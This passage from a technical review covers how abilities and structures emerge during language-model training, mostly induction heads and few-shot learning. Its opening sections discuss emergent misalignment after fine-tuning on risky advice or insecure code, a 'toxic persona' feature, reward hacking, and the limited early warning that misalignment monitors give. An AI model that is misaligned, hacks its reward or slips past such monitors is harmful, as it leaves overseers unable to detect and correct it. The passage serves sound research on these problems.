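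Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce that link in a 14-billion-weight model that they fine-tuned on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. To detect turns, they measured the similarity between two directions at each checkpoint, from the adapter's current position to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. If the adapter moves in a straight line, the directions are opposite and their similarity is −1. If it reverses, the similarity is +1.

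Rao and colleagues found a sudden turn near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not line up with the rate of misaligned answers. In the later phases, the similarity rose and fell many times whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. They conclude that the signal does not reliably predict the behavior.

The evidence against the link has a flaw. The paper compares the turn near step 200, which occurred in the simple two-vector adapter, with misalignment scores from a much larger adapter, although it reports the same oscillating pattern in both set-ups. The behavior is also sensitive to the data. At first, just 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and further risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

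A better behavioral metric might remove the lag. Rao and colleagues asked eight questions 50 times each and had another language model score the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so a model could become noticeably worse without any answer's alignment score falling below 30. The metric can also miss rare misbehavior. If 0.2% of a model's answers were misaligned, a sample of 400 independent answers would contain no misaligned ones about 45% of the time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark study, found that the measured misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions, and that a low rate can hide large shifts in particular behaviors. Almost any continuous internal measure would seem to change before a metric like this.

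The same doubt applies to a more striking result from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in misaligned models made such answers less common.

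Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples, varying the share that were bad. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while measured misalignment was still 0%. Misaligned answers did not appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

The experiment trained a separate model for each share of bad data, so it shows that the feature responds to a smaller share than the behavioral test does. It doesn't show that the feature changes at an earlier training step when the data stay the same. The grader also applied a strict threshold, so the 0% result may hide small changes in the answers.

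Early warning within a run looks less promising. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested a monitor that predicts a model's misalignment rate at each checkpoint and raises an alarm when the predicted rate passes 6%. In the 24 test runs where both the predicted and observed rates passed 6%, the alarm came before the observed rate crossed the threshold in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in 4. The mean lead was 0.4 steps. This is roughly what one would expect from a monitor that estimates the current rate.

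*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a longer lag between two kinds of behavior, coding skill and broad misalignment. It fine-tuned several models on insecure code for 40 steps and tested them every five steps. On average, a model had learned 93% of the coding skill before it became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Developers could have done this without looking inside the model. But the lag may be partly due to the tests missing small rises in misalignment.

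### An ability that fades

Structure and behavior can also change separately late in training, when a network loses an ability it had. Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that in-context learning, in which a network works out the answer from the prompt, can be transient. According to Barez and colleagues, it arises in small artificial tasks and then gives way to in-weights learning, in which the network recalls the answer from its weights, while the training loss is still falling. The loss alone would not show that the network had changed how it gets its answers. Regularization, which discourages certain kinds of weights, affects how long in-context learning lasts.

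Whether a structural marker tracks this change depends on what happens to the heads. They might lose their function, so that prefix-matching scores fall along with the ability. They might take on a different function. Or they might keep attending to the right tokens while later parts of the network stop using their output, so the scores would stay high after the behavior disappeared. Chen and colleagues raise this last possibility in their discussion of syntactic heads, and compare such leftover heads to the human tailbone.

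Some attention heads have lost or changed their function in models that kept the ability to learn in context. The strongest early induction heads in OLMoE lost nearly all their focus while other heads joined the circuit. Barez and colleagues also cite work in which induction heads turned into function-vector heads, which carry a compact code for a task. A falling prefix-matching score in one head is therefore not enough to show that the network has lost in-context learning, nor does a high score show that the network still relies on that head.

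The test could be misleading here too. If the network has memorized the same answer that the prompt gives, it can pass without using the prompt, so the test would miss the loss of in-context learning. If the two answers differ, a network that can still learn from the prompt but relies more on its memory would fail. Testing with new items, for which the network has no memorized answers, avoids both problems.

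### What a dependable lead would offer

An internal signal that reliably came before a harmful ability would give developers time to act. They could save a checkpoint, change the training data, test the model more closely or stop training. Barez and colleagues describe a loop in which developers track a quantity during training, decide in advance what range is acceptable, intervene if the quantity leaves that range, and test whether the intervention worked. They note that no published system carries out the whole loop at scale.

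Golwala tried a small version of this with grokking. When the flag appeared, the training software changed the learning rate, the weight decay or both. Raising them made generalization happen sooner, and lowering them delayed it. In a separate test, stopping training shortly after the flag saved 18.6% of the steps on average. The flag usually comes before generalization, but its lead ranges from 9% to 73% of the run, so a developer can use it to tell that generalization is likely but not when to expect it.

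Choosing a threshold also means trading early warning against false alarms. In Howe's study, no run had a Fourier share above 0.8 without generalizing, so that threshold gave no false alarms. But accuracy jumped as the structural measures were finishing their rise, leaving little warning. Runs reached the lower threshold of 0.45 earlier, though some stalled runs passed it too. One had a share of 0.54 and a test accuracy of only 28% when training ended at 50,000 epochs.

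Most of these signals also require researchers to know what they are looking for. As with the learning coefficient, nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective, as Barez and colleagues note. Researchers define a marker from the finished mechanism and then apply it to old checkpoints, which is impossible for an ability that no model has yet shown. Wang and colleagues made some progress by ranking 2.1 million features by how much more active they became on the fine-tuning data, without any test of misalignment. The toxic persona feature was among the top 100, but someone would still have had to recognize its importance.

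Signals may not carry over between models either. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) extracted a "misalignment direction" from the internal activity of a model fine-tuned on insecure code. Removing that direction from a copy of the same model trained on bad medical advice made the copy more misaligned, while removing the copy's own direction made it less so. A monitor built on the first model could therefore give the wrong reading on the second.

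Barez and colleagues describe a forecasting model that uses measurements from training to predict whether reward hacking will follow. In reward hacking, a network finds ways to score highly while the quality of its work falls. The measurements include the reward model's uncertainty and the diversity of the network's outputs. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, the forecasting model would rank the first as riskier 82% of the time.

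## If one change is blocked or moved, do the others follow?

Timing alone cannot show whether induction heads cause the gain in in-context learning or something else causes both, but an experiment that changes only one of them can. If the heads cause the gain, preventing them from forming should prevent it, and helping them form sooner should make it appear earlier. If a third change causes both, blocking only the heads should not remove the gain.

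Disabling a head in a finished model tests whether the model needs it at that checkpoint. As Barez and colleagues point out, this does not show that the formation of the circuit caused the ability to develop. A network that never formed the head might have learned the same ability another way, as the BERT models with suppressed syntactic attention partly did. A head might also be essential early in training and unnecessary later. To test either possibility, researchers have to intervene during training.

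### Induction in a single layer

A head attends mostly to positions whose key vectors match the current token's query vector. Ordinary one-layer models cannot form induction heads because a position's key in the first layer describes only the token at that position.

Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle with a modification they call smeared keys. Each head mixes the key k at position j with the key at the position before it:

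new key at j = σ(α) × k_j + (1 − σ(α)) × k_(j−1)

Here α is a number that each head learns along with its weights, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. If training pushes σ(α) down to 0.1, the key for "chair" in "plum chair river plum" is a mix with nine-tenths of its weight on the key for "plum". The second "plum" can then attend to "chair" without relying on an earlier layer.

The researchers trained one-layer and two-layer models with smeared keys, each alongside an ordinary model trained the same way. They reasoned that if induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, the one-layer model should now go through the phase change and deeper models might go through it sooner. If induction heads are only one of several sources, part of the gain might come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer model developed the in-context learning that one-layer models otherwise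 lack, and the two-layer model went through its phase change earlier than its ordinary counterpart. In the main text, the researchers also report an earlier phase change in larger models, but they present smeared-key models with only one and two layers.

A one-layer model has no earlier head to combine with, yet its in-context learning improved. This is good evidence against the shared cause that worried Olsson and colleagues, a general ability to combine layers. They rate the evidence for large models as weak. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain, which leaves open whether larger models also use other mechanisms and whether the mechanism changes during training.

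### Disabling one head at a time

Olsson and colleagues also ran more than 50,000 ablations on the heads of their small models, covering every saved checkpoint. They first ran a model normally and recorded where each head attended. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all the other heads forced to keep their original attention patterns. This method measures the information a head passes on but not its influence on where later heads attend, so it will understate the importance of a previous-token head, whose role in the circuit is to steer the induction head's attention.

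In small models without MLP layers, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Disabling most of the other heads increased the difference. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or by copying from the context. When an ablation damages the general knowledge, the context seems to help more, so the difference can grow because the model has become worse.

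The results for small models with MLP layers are only suggestive. An MLP layer may use input from two heads but work nearly as well with one, so disabling either would have little effect. In a six-layer model with MLPs, disabling one induction head changed the token-loss difference in the opposite direction from the others, and the researchers could not explain why. They did no ablations on the full-scale models because the compute required grows faster than model size. By their formula, testing a model ten times as large takes about 21 times as much compute.

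### Supplying parts of the circuit

Ablating heads one at a time can also mislead, because redundancy between heads can make an important one look nearly useless. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer, and all eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. Disabling the strongest one lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and disabling any other had almost no effect. But when they kept the strongest and disabled the other seven, the network still got 98% of answers right.

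In their task, the network sees two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then has to label a third picture showing one of the same two characters. The labels are assigned at random in every sequence, so the network can only find the answer in the prompt. It first learned to guess between the two labels shown, which gave 50% accuracy and a long plateau in the loss. Then the loss fell suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99%, as second-layer heads began to attend to the correct label.

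To find out what was delaying this jump, the researchers used a technique they call clamping. Throughout training, they replaced part of the circuit's computation with a perfect version, so the network had to learn only the rest. In the table, "matching" means finding the earlier picture that matches the current one, and "copying" means turning the attended label into an answer.

| Parts supplied from the start | Course of the loss |
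|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Nearly the same |
| Everything the first layer does | A sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | A short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer and copying | Close to a smooth decline |
| The first layer and matching | A smooth decline with no jump |

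Singh and colleagues conclude that the jump comes from three interacting parts: the first layer, matching and copying. Muşat and colleagues traced essentially the same three parts in the weights of their simplified model. A network learns each part fairly smoothly when the other two are already in place, and the plateau appears when it has to learn several together.

The data determine which part causes the delay. With more kinds of character, the network took longer to learn matching but not copying, and with more possible labels, it took longer to learn copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the jump in ordinary training, so the timing of the jump alone doesn't show which part was responsible.

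The experiment also shows how checkpoints can mislead. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from ordinary training, gave each one a perfect attention pattern and measured how well it did. The ability to copy appeared in a sudden jump by this measure, but the network learned it smoothly when they used clamping during training. In ordinary training, copying develops alongside parts it depends on, so the jump doesn't mean that copying is hard to learn on its own. Clamping also introduces distortions. Supplying the first layer's output made the task slightly easier than the original, and forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token slowed learning severely. The network is also very small, and its task is artificial.

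### Moving induction heads with data

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, changed how induction heads developed in a 3-million-parameter language model without changing its architecture. They estimated which training tokens were most closely tied to the induction circuit and gave those tokens more or less weight in training. The circuit did not form when the tokens had less weight, and induction heads formed earlier and were stronger when they had more.

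Timing seems to matter too. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) gave extra weight to induction examples for 500 steps at a time. Induction scores rose rapidly when this was done at steps 4,000 to 4,500 or 5,000 to 5,500, but when it was done too early, the heads formed late or were unstable. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) points to a slower build-up. It identified the training samples that contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over the whole run, not bunched around the jump. Induction still developed when 95% of the samples were masked between steps 1,400 and 1,500, as the heads were emerging. The two results are compatible, because a network may need to reach a certain state before extra examples help, while the examples that bring it there can come from any part of training.

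These experiments show that the heads follow the data, but the more important test is whether other abilities follow the heads.

### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran that test on models with 1 billion weights. They trained one model normally and another with a method they call HAPAX, both on the same 41.7 billion tokens. In the HAPAX model, a token did not count towards the loss if it and the token before it had appeared together earlier in the text. In "plum chair river plum chair", the second "chair" would not count because "plum chair" is a repeat, but the second "plum" would count because "river plum" is new. The rule removed 13.2 billion tokens (31.7%) from the loss, though the model could still read them as context.

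By the end of training, the model was much worse at copying than the ordinary model, with 66% lower accuracy on repeated random tokens. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and that head developed gradually over 1,800 steps instead of suddenly. The bump in the loss disappeared, and the token-loss difference drifted downwards during training instead of jumping.

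A model that trains on fewer tokens might do worse at everything, so Şahin and colleagues trained a control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. At step 5,000, the control copied random text with 93.5% accuracy, against 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX. HAPAX therefore copied poorly because of which tokens its rule removed, not how many. The control ran for only 5,000 steps, so its results don't establish how random masking would affect the models' abilities at the end of training.

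The behavioral test was few-shot accuracy on 34 tasks in which the model has to produce an answer instead of picking it out of the prompt. One task gives five countries with their capitals and asks for the capital of a sixth. Others include translating words, changing verbs into the past tense and classifying news articles. In some tasks, the correct answer can still appear in the prompt by chance, because an example may have the same label as the question. Şahin and colleagues therefore tested the models again without those examples.

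| Test | Ordinary model | HAPAX | Stricter HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal examples | 20.6% | 19.5% | 10.9% |
| No example shares the correct answer | 15.1% | 22.1% | 12.8% |

HAPAX did about as well as the ordinary model on the normal test and better on the second test. Its accuracy began to rise at about the same time. In two more pairs of runs, both models stayed below 3% on the second test until step 3,000, then improved together. Blocking the phase change therefore did not noticeably delay these abilities.

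On tasks that depend on copying, however, HAPAX did worse than the ordinary model in all but one of the cases where the two differed significantly. When choosing the first of three listed words, for example, the ordinary model was right 94.9% of the time and HAPAX 19.1%.

The higher score of 22.1% is harder to interpret than the similar timing. Besides no longer rewarding copying, the HAPAX rule teaches the model that repetition is usually wrong, because after a repeated word the loss counts the next token only if it differs from what followed the word before. As a sign of this, Şahin and colleagues found that six of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest prefix-matching scores made the correct token less likely. A model that avoids repeating the prompt has an advantage on a test where the correct answer never appears in the prompt. On judging whether a text is positive or negative, HAPAX scored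 17.4% with normal examples and 36.8% when none of them had the correct label, while the ordinary model fell from 64.6% to 2.7%. At least part of the difference when the correct label is missing therefore comes from the ordinary model copying the wrong labels.

HAPAX also outperformed the ordinary model on tasks where the correct answer rarely appears among the examples. On word tasks such as plurals and past tenses, it scored 39.8% to the ordinary model's 30.3%, whichever way the researchers chose the examples. This is better evidence that such abilities do not need the phase change, though the ordinary model could still have lost points by copying wrong answers from the prompt.

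HAPAX weakened copying without eliminating it, so the remaining induction heads could still have helped. The stricter version tested this by also ignoring near-repeats, such as "National" with and without a space before it. This removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss and lowered copying accuracy by 89%. Average few-shot accuracy fell below the ordinary model's on both tests, but the model still named capitals about as accurately, at 29.1% compared with 29.6%. The lower average could mean that some tasks need a little induction, or only that the model lost more than half of its training signal. Şahin and colleagues did not train a random-masking control for this version, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

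The main comparison uses one training run of each kind. The two additional pairs used different random seeds, hardware and numerical precision, and showed the same general pattern. A larger pair with 2.8 billion weights also showed it, with HAPAX scoring 30.3% and the ordinary model 18.4% when no example shared the correct answer. Accuracy was still low on many tasks, including translation, where the 1-billion-weight models scored 4 to 6%. Results on tasks that neither model has really learned provide little evidence about what those skills depend on.

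### Adding more copying

If few-shot ability depended mainly on induction heads, extra practice at copying might improve it. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added short passages to the training text, each containing 20 random tokens followed by the same 20. In other versions, they reversed the second half, either always or based on a coin flip. The passages were frequent at first and gradually disappeared by the end of training. They compared these models with ones trained only on natural text, using the same amount of computation. They tested three model sizes, from 130 million to 1 billion weights, with three runs of each kind.

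This experiment complements HAPAX by adding copying instead of suppressing it. At the two smaller sizes, models trained with copying passages had strong induction heads in earlier layers than models trained on natural text. At 1 billion weights, the natural-text models had stronger heads, which does not fit the paper's general claim that the passages reliably increase induction activity. Models of all sizes hardly learned to copy backwards from the reversed passages.

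Adding the passages barely changed few-shot results on 14 standard benchmarks. At 1 billion weights, for instance, the best result with added passages was 24.3, compared with 24.2 for natural text. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalizing a word or choosing the first item from a list, the largest natural-text models did clearly better. The models with added passages also predicted ordinary text less well, probably in part because the passages replaced some natural text.

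Sabry and Belz then disabled the top 2% of induction heads in each layer and, for comparison, the same number of heads chosen at random. The table shows the percentage change in the score on the simpler tasks.

| Model size | Natural text: induction heads disabled | Natural text: random heads disabled | Added copying: induction heads disabled | Added copying: random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
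| 130 million | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 500 million | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Disabling induction heads hurt the natural-text models more than the models trained with added passages. Sabry and Belz infer that the natural-text models' heads were more "load-bearing", while the added passages produced more redundant ones. The redundancy that Singh and colleagues found makes this plausible, but it also means that induction could be important even when ablation causes only a small drop. Disabling random heads improved the smallest model's performance by 17%, which suggests that these measurements are noisy. All of them come from the final checkpoint, so they can't show whether the added passages made induction heads form earlier in training.

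### Which markers stay together

A model can learn to copy without a high prefix-matching score. Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to block induction heads directly by adding the score to the loss as a penalty, much as Chen and colleagues had penalized syntactic attention. The penalty lowered the scores, but the model still learned to copy random text by attending to a position one token away from the one the score measures. They also tried resetting any head whose score passed 0.3, but in a model with 160 million weights, this produced three times as many induction heads as normal training. Models seem to learn some way to copy as long as training rewards it, so the researchers changed the reward instead.

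When induction heads formed, four markers changed together: the number of heads with high prefix-matching scores, accuracy on repeated random text, the bump in the loss, and the jump in the token-loss difference. The smeared-key experiment made induction easier, and in-context learning shifted in the same way. Under the HAPAX rule, nearly a third of tokens complete a pair that has already occurred, so the size of the loss bump makes sense.

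The token-loss difference changes along with the others only because it includes tokens that a model can copy. Şahin and colleagues recalculated it using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The ordinary model then showed no sudden jump, and its curve was statistically indistinguishable from that of HAPAX. Olsson and colleagues' evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning is therefore strongest for in-context learning that consists of repeating earlier text.

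Few-shot accuracy on tasks that require a new answer did not follow the other changes. It appeared at about the same time with or without the phase change, and adding copying passages did not reliably improve it. Ablations of finished models also suggest that few-shot accuracy is separate from the token-loss difference. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), disabling induction heads mainly reduced the token-loss difference, while disabling function-vector heads mainly reduced few-shot accuracy.

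## Do copying and few-shot learning arrive together?

Researchers once credited induction heads with both copying text from a prompt and few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples. Olsson and colleagues based this conclusion on the token-loss difference, and others extended it after finding that disabling induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy. If one mechanism served both skills but they appeared at different times, the delay would closely parallel the one between children's conservation of number and of weight. This makes the pair the best-studied candidate for décalage in networks.

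### A test for décalage

A case of décalage in a network should meet three conditions:

- An intervention, such as disabling an attention head, shows that the same component serves both skills.
- The skills arrive at different times.
- The gap remains when researchers measure the skills in another way.

To show that copying and few-shot learning depend on a shared component, researchers need to disable it and check that both skills get worse, by clearly more than when they disable random components. Correlations are not enough, because attention heads that score high on one skill may also tend to score high on the other without contributing to both. They also need to run this test near the time when the later skill appears, because heads can change their function during training.

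Changing the metric rules out delays that come from scoring. In Aoyama and colleagues' runs, for example, copying accuracy lagged, but the lag was hardly visible in mean rank.

If no component serves both skills, the network has two separate mechanisms, or one mechanism developed from the other. Psychologists could not run this test on children because they cannot switch off a mental operation to see which abilities are lost.

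### Disabling one kind of head and sparing the other

The main alternative to the induction head as an explanation of few-shot learning is the function-vector head, whose output compactly encodes the task shown in the examples. To find these heads, researchers record each head's average output on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving a word's opposite. They then shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that "hot" might be paired with "small" and "big" with "cold", and replace the head's output with the recorded average. The head's function-vector score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer.

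*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Seven models had no head in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap between the two top groups was 5% to 15%. The scores were still related. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on function-vector score.

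This correlation can make ablation results misleading. Yin and Steinhardt first disabled the top-scoring induction heads and, separately, the top-scoring function-vector heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy most, but disabling induction heads also reduced it more than disabling random heads did. The two effects converged as they disabled more heads, perhaps because the two sets overlapped more.

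They then repeated the ablations with what they call exclusion, which skips any head that ranks in the top 2% for the other kind. Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 heads, so its top 2% is about 20 heads. To disable 50 induction heads in that model, a researcher skips the 20 strongest function-vector heads and takes the 50 remaining heads with the highest induction scores. In models with more than 1 billion weights, disabling induction heads now reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads still reduced it severely. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

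The result is good evidence that few-shot learning in larger models does not depend on most induction heads. But both versions of the exclusion experiment spare any head in the top 2% on both scores, and décalage would require such a head. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the earlier damage from disabling induction heads mostly to heads with both properties. A direct test would be to disable only those heads and check whether copying and few-shot accuracy both fall.

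Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a similar division within copying itself. They gave models a list of ten words and asked them to repeat the words, translate them or give synonyms. Some heads, which they call token induction heads, copy one token at a time. Concept induction heads attend to the end of a multi-token word and carry its meaning. In Llama 2 7B, disabling the token heads ruined the copying of nonsense but not translation, while disabling the concept heads ruined translation but not the copying of nonsense. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, because it could use either route. With 32 token heads disabled, it paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have copied word for word. Results for three other models were similar, though less clear for Pythia 6.9B.

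### Why the token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy disagree

The same ablations gave the opposite result for the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million weights, disabling induction heads changed this difference more than disabling function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy measure very different things, and that treating them as one ability explains much of the conflict with earlier work.

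Part of the disagreement comes from measuring in-context learning as the loss at an early token minus the loss at a later one. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* measured how much the loss rose at each position when 9% of heads were disabled. The increase largely leveled off after the first tokens for function-vector heads but kept growing with position for induction heads. Suppose disabling function-vector heads adds 0.3 nats to the loss at both the 50th and the 500th token. The model is worse at both tokens, but the difference between the two losses stays the same. If disabling induction heads adds 0.1 nats at the 50th token and 0.3 at the 500th, the difference falls by 0.2 nats.

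In the same study, few-shot scores rose during training while the token-loss difference fell, because the models improved more on early tokens than on later ones. A researcher who used the token-loss difference to track few-shot learning would have wrongly concluded that the ability was declining.

Few-shot accuracy also combines two abilities, recognizing a familiar task from the examples and learning a new one from them. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that these abilities compete during training, and that models do worse at in-context learning when the competition is stronger.

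When few-shot learning appears depends on what counts as success. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a model with about 1 billion weights and saved a checkpoint every 200 steps. Their prompts labeled pairs of words with numbers, for example 0 for a fruit followed by a month and 1 for a month followed by a fruit. At about step 400, more examples began to help the model answer with a number, right or wrong. It began to give the right number at about step 1,400 and learned harder judgments about how two words were related from about step 2,000.

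Some heads' copying scores had started to rise at step 200, so few-shot learning came about 200 steps after copying if an answer only has to be in the right format, and about 1,200 steps after if it has to be correct. Ren and colleagues note that a model can get the format right just by copying an earlier label. A correct answer must be in the right format, so the order of those two milestones is a measurement sequence in Brainerd's sense. The study has a single training run and no interventions, so it cannot show which heads produced either ability.

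### When heads change their function

Yin and Steinhardt also followed both kinds of head through training in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, or roughly 2 billion tokens, and their scores then leveled off or declined slightly. Function-vector scores began to rise around step 16,000, or roughly 32 billion tokens, and kept rising to the end. These dates are rough because the study used only eight checkpoints per model. Induction heads also came first in the 3-billion-weight models of the depth-growth study.

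Many of the heads that were strong function-vector heads by the end of training began as induction heads. Their induction scores rose along with those of the other induction heads, then declined as their function-vector scores grew. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed from function-vector heads to induction heads. Feucht and colleagues saw a similar pattern in OLMo 2 7B, where some concept heads were first good at copying tokens, but it was less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

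Few-shot accuracy in Pythia began to improve at about the same time as the induction heads appeared, some 15,000 steps before the function-vector heads, and went on improving gradually. The two kinds of head appeared at clearly different times, while copying and few-shot learning seem to have begun together. The early improvement could come mainly from tasks that a model can solve by copying. Plotting accuracy separately for each task would show whether it did.

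Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. The first is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, a simple mechanism that helps the network find a better one. This fits the heads that change from one type to the other, but not the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training. The second is that the changing heads do both jobs, and their induction scores fall only because their attention serves more purposes. If so, function-vector heads with no induction ability should matter less, but disabling them hurts performance a lot.

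Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing the first conjecture by removing induction heads during training. The closest experiment so far is HAPAX, in which Şahin and colleagues suppressed copying throughout training. Few-shot accuracy still rose at the usual time on tasks that need answers that don't appear in the prompt. This counts against the view that strong induction heads are a necessary step toward few-shot learning, though they may still be a common one.

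### Copying a label, withholding it and choosing the right one

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies few-shot classification with made-up labels. A prompt might contain two sentences about food labeled "foo" and two about films labeled "bar", followed by another sentence about food for the model to label. The model could not have learned in training what "foo" means, so it has to learn that from the prompt.

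Gao and Gao traced how few-shot classification works in three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence, such as food, into the model's internal vector at the label that follows. In later layers, about 90 "reader" heads in one of the models compare the new sentence's class with the stored classes and copy the matching label. Other heads detect whether any label has occurred twice. If none has, the reader heads attend to the first token of the prompt, and the model tends to withhold a label.

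Gao and Gao then tested checkpoints of OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Each prompt had four examples. Half of the prompts used two labels twice each, and the other half used four labels once each. The table shows the number of training tokens at which each ability appeared.

| Ability | 1 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a label when labels repeat | By 21 billion (first checkpoint) | By 42 billion (first checkpoint) |
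| Usually withholds a label when none repeats | Between 315 and 839 billion | By 42 billion (first checkpoint) |
| Prefers the label of the matching class when none repeats | Never, up to 4 trillion | By 630 billion |

Gao and Gao describe this as a fixed order of copying, withholding and retrieving by class. Neither model shows the full sequence. The smaller one never learns to retrieve by class, and the larger one can already copy and withhold at its first checkpoint, so either could have come first. The evidence for retrieval is also weak. At 630 billion tokens, the larger model was right on 67% of 30 prompts, or about 20. If each prompt is a choice between a right and a wrong label, random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

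When retrieval appears in training may also depend on the prompts. On prompts with repeated labels, the smaller model slightly favored the right label at its first checkpoint, by 0.11 nats. Both labels occurred twice in those prompts, so repetition alone would not favor either one. But with so few prompts, the preference could be noise.

According to Gao and Gao, the dependencies between the parts require this order, since a model cannot withhold a label before it can copy one, or match classes before it has stored them. That explains why copying comes early, but not why withholding should come before retrieval. Their own experiment suggests that withholding need not come first. They trained six small transformers from scratch on a version of the task, and all six learned to retrieve labels by class without any mechanism for withholding. The mechanism appeared only when Gao and Gao made the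 answers unpredictable on prompts without repeated labels, so that looking up a label there no longer helped.

Copying and withholding come closest to meeting the conditions for décalage. At the first checkpoint of the smaller OLMo model, disabling 16 heads that detect repeated labels turned its slight preference for the right label into a strong preference for the wrong one. At the end of training, disabling them made the model answer with a label on 73% of prompts without repeats, up from 17%. The same heads therefore affect both abilities, which appeared at least 290 billion tokens apart. But some of the 16 may serve one ability and some the other, and in the fully trained 7-billion-weight model, disabling them had the opposite effect on withholding. Withholding is also judged only by whether the model's top prediction is a label. The total probability of all the labels might have changed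 gradually, which would make the gap between the two abilities smaller.

The evidence is against copying and retrieval using the same heads. In Llama 3.2 3B, disabling the 16 heads with the highest induction scores raised the right label's advantage by about one nat, so these heads were not helping the model choose it. They kept the reader heads' attention on the first token.

### Three plateaus, three circuits

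*Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses a small problem that copying cannot solve. Each of three hidden tasks assigns its own random labels to the same set of items. The network sees four items labeled under one task and has to label a fifth item that is not among them, so it must work out which task the examples come from.

Accuracy in a two-layer transformer with one head per layer rose in steps, to 30–40%, then about 75%, then 100%. Attention changed at each step:

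- At the first plateau, the network ignored the examples and relied on what it had memorized about the fifth item, which left it guessing among the three tasks.
- At the second, it also attended to the labels in the prompt, but not to which item each one belonged to.
- At the third, the first layer joined each item to its label and the second layer read the joined pairs.

The labels alone help the network rule out answers. Suppose there are only two tasks, one labeling "brick" as 2 and the other as 5, and no two items share a label within a task. If 5 appears in the prompt as another item's label, then "brick" must be 2. With K items and four examples, this happens with probability 4/(K − 1), and otherwise the network guesses between 2 and 5. The expected accuracy is 79% with 8 items and 56% with 32. Minegishi and colleagues trained networks that could use only this kind of attention, and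 their accuracy closely matched this calculation.

Each plateau therefore has its own circuit, and a gap between plateaus is not décalage. The final circuit has one link to copying, since its first layer joins each label to the item before it, as a previous-token head does. The researchers conclude that practice at copying may contribute to the ability to infer tasks. But they reproduced the ordinary copying circuit in a separate setting, with one task and the answer always in the prompt, so the comparison does not show when the two abilities appear within one network.

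The sequence also depends on the data and the architecture. When items of the same kind varied more, the network skipped the second plateau, and with enough variation it skipped the first as well. With two heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly. One head specialized in memorized answers while the other moved through the remaining circuits. The second head's attention patterns still changed abruptly, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

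### Décalage or a succession of mechanisms?

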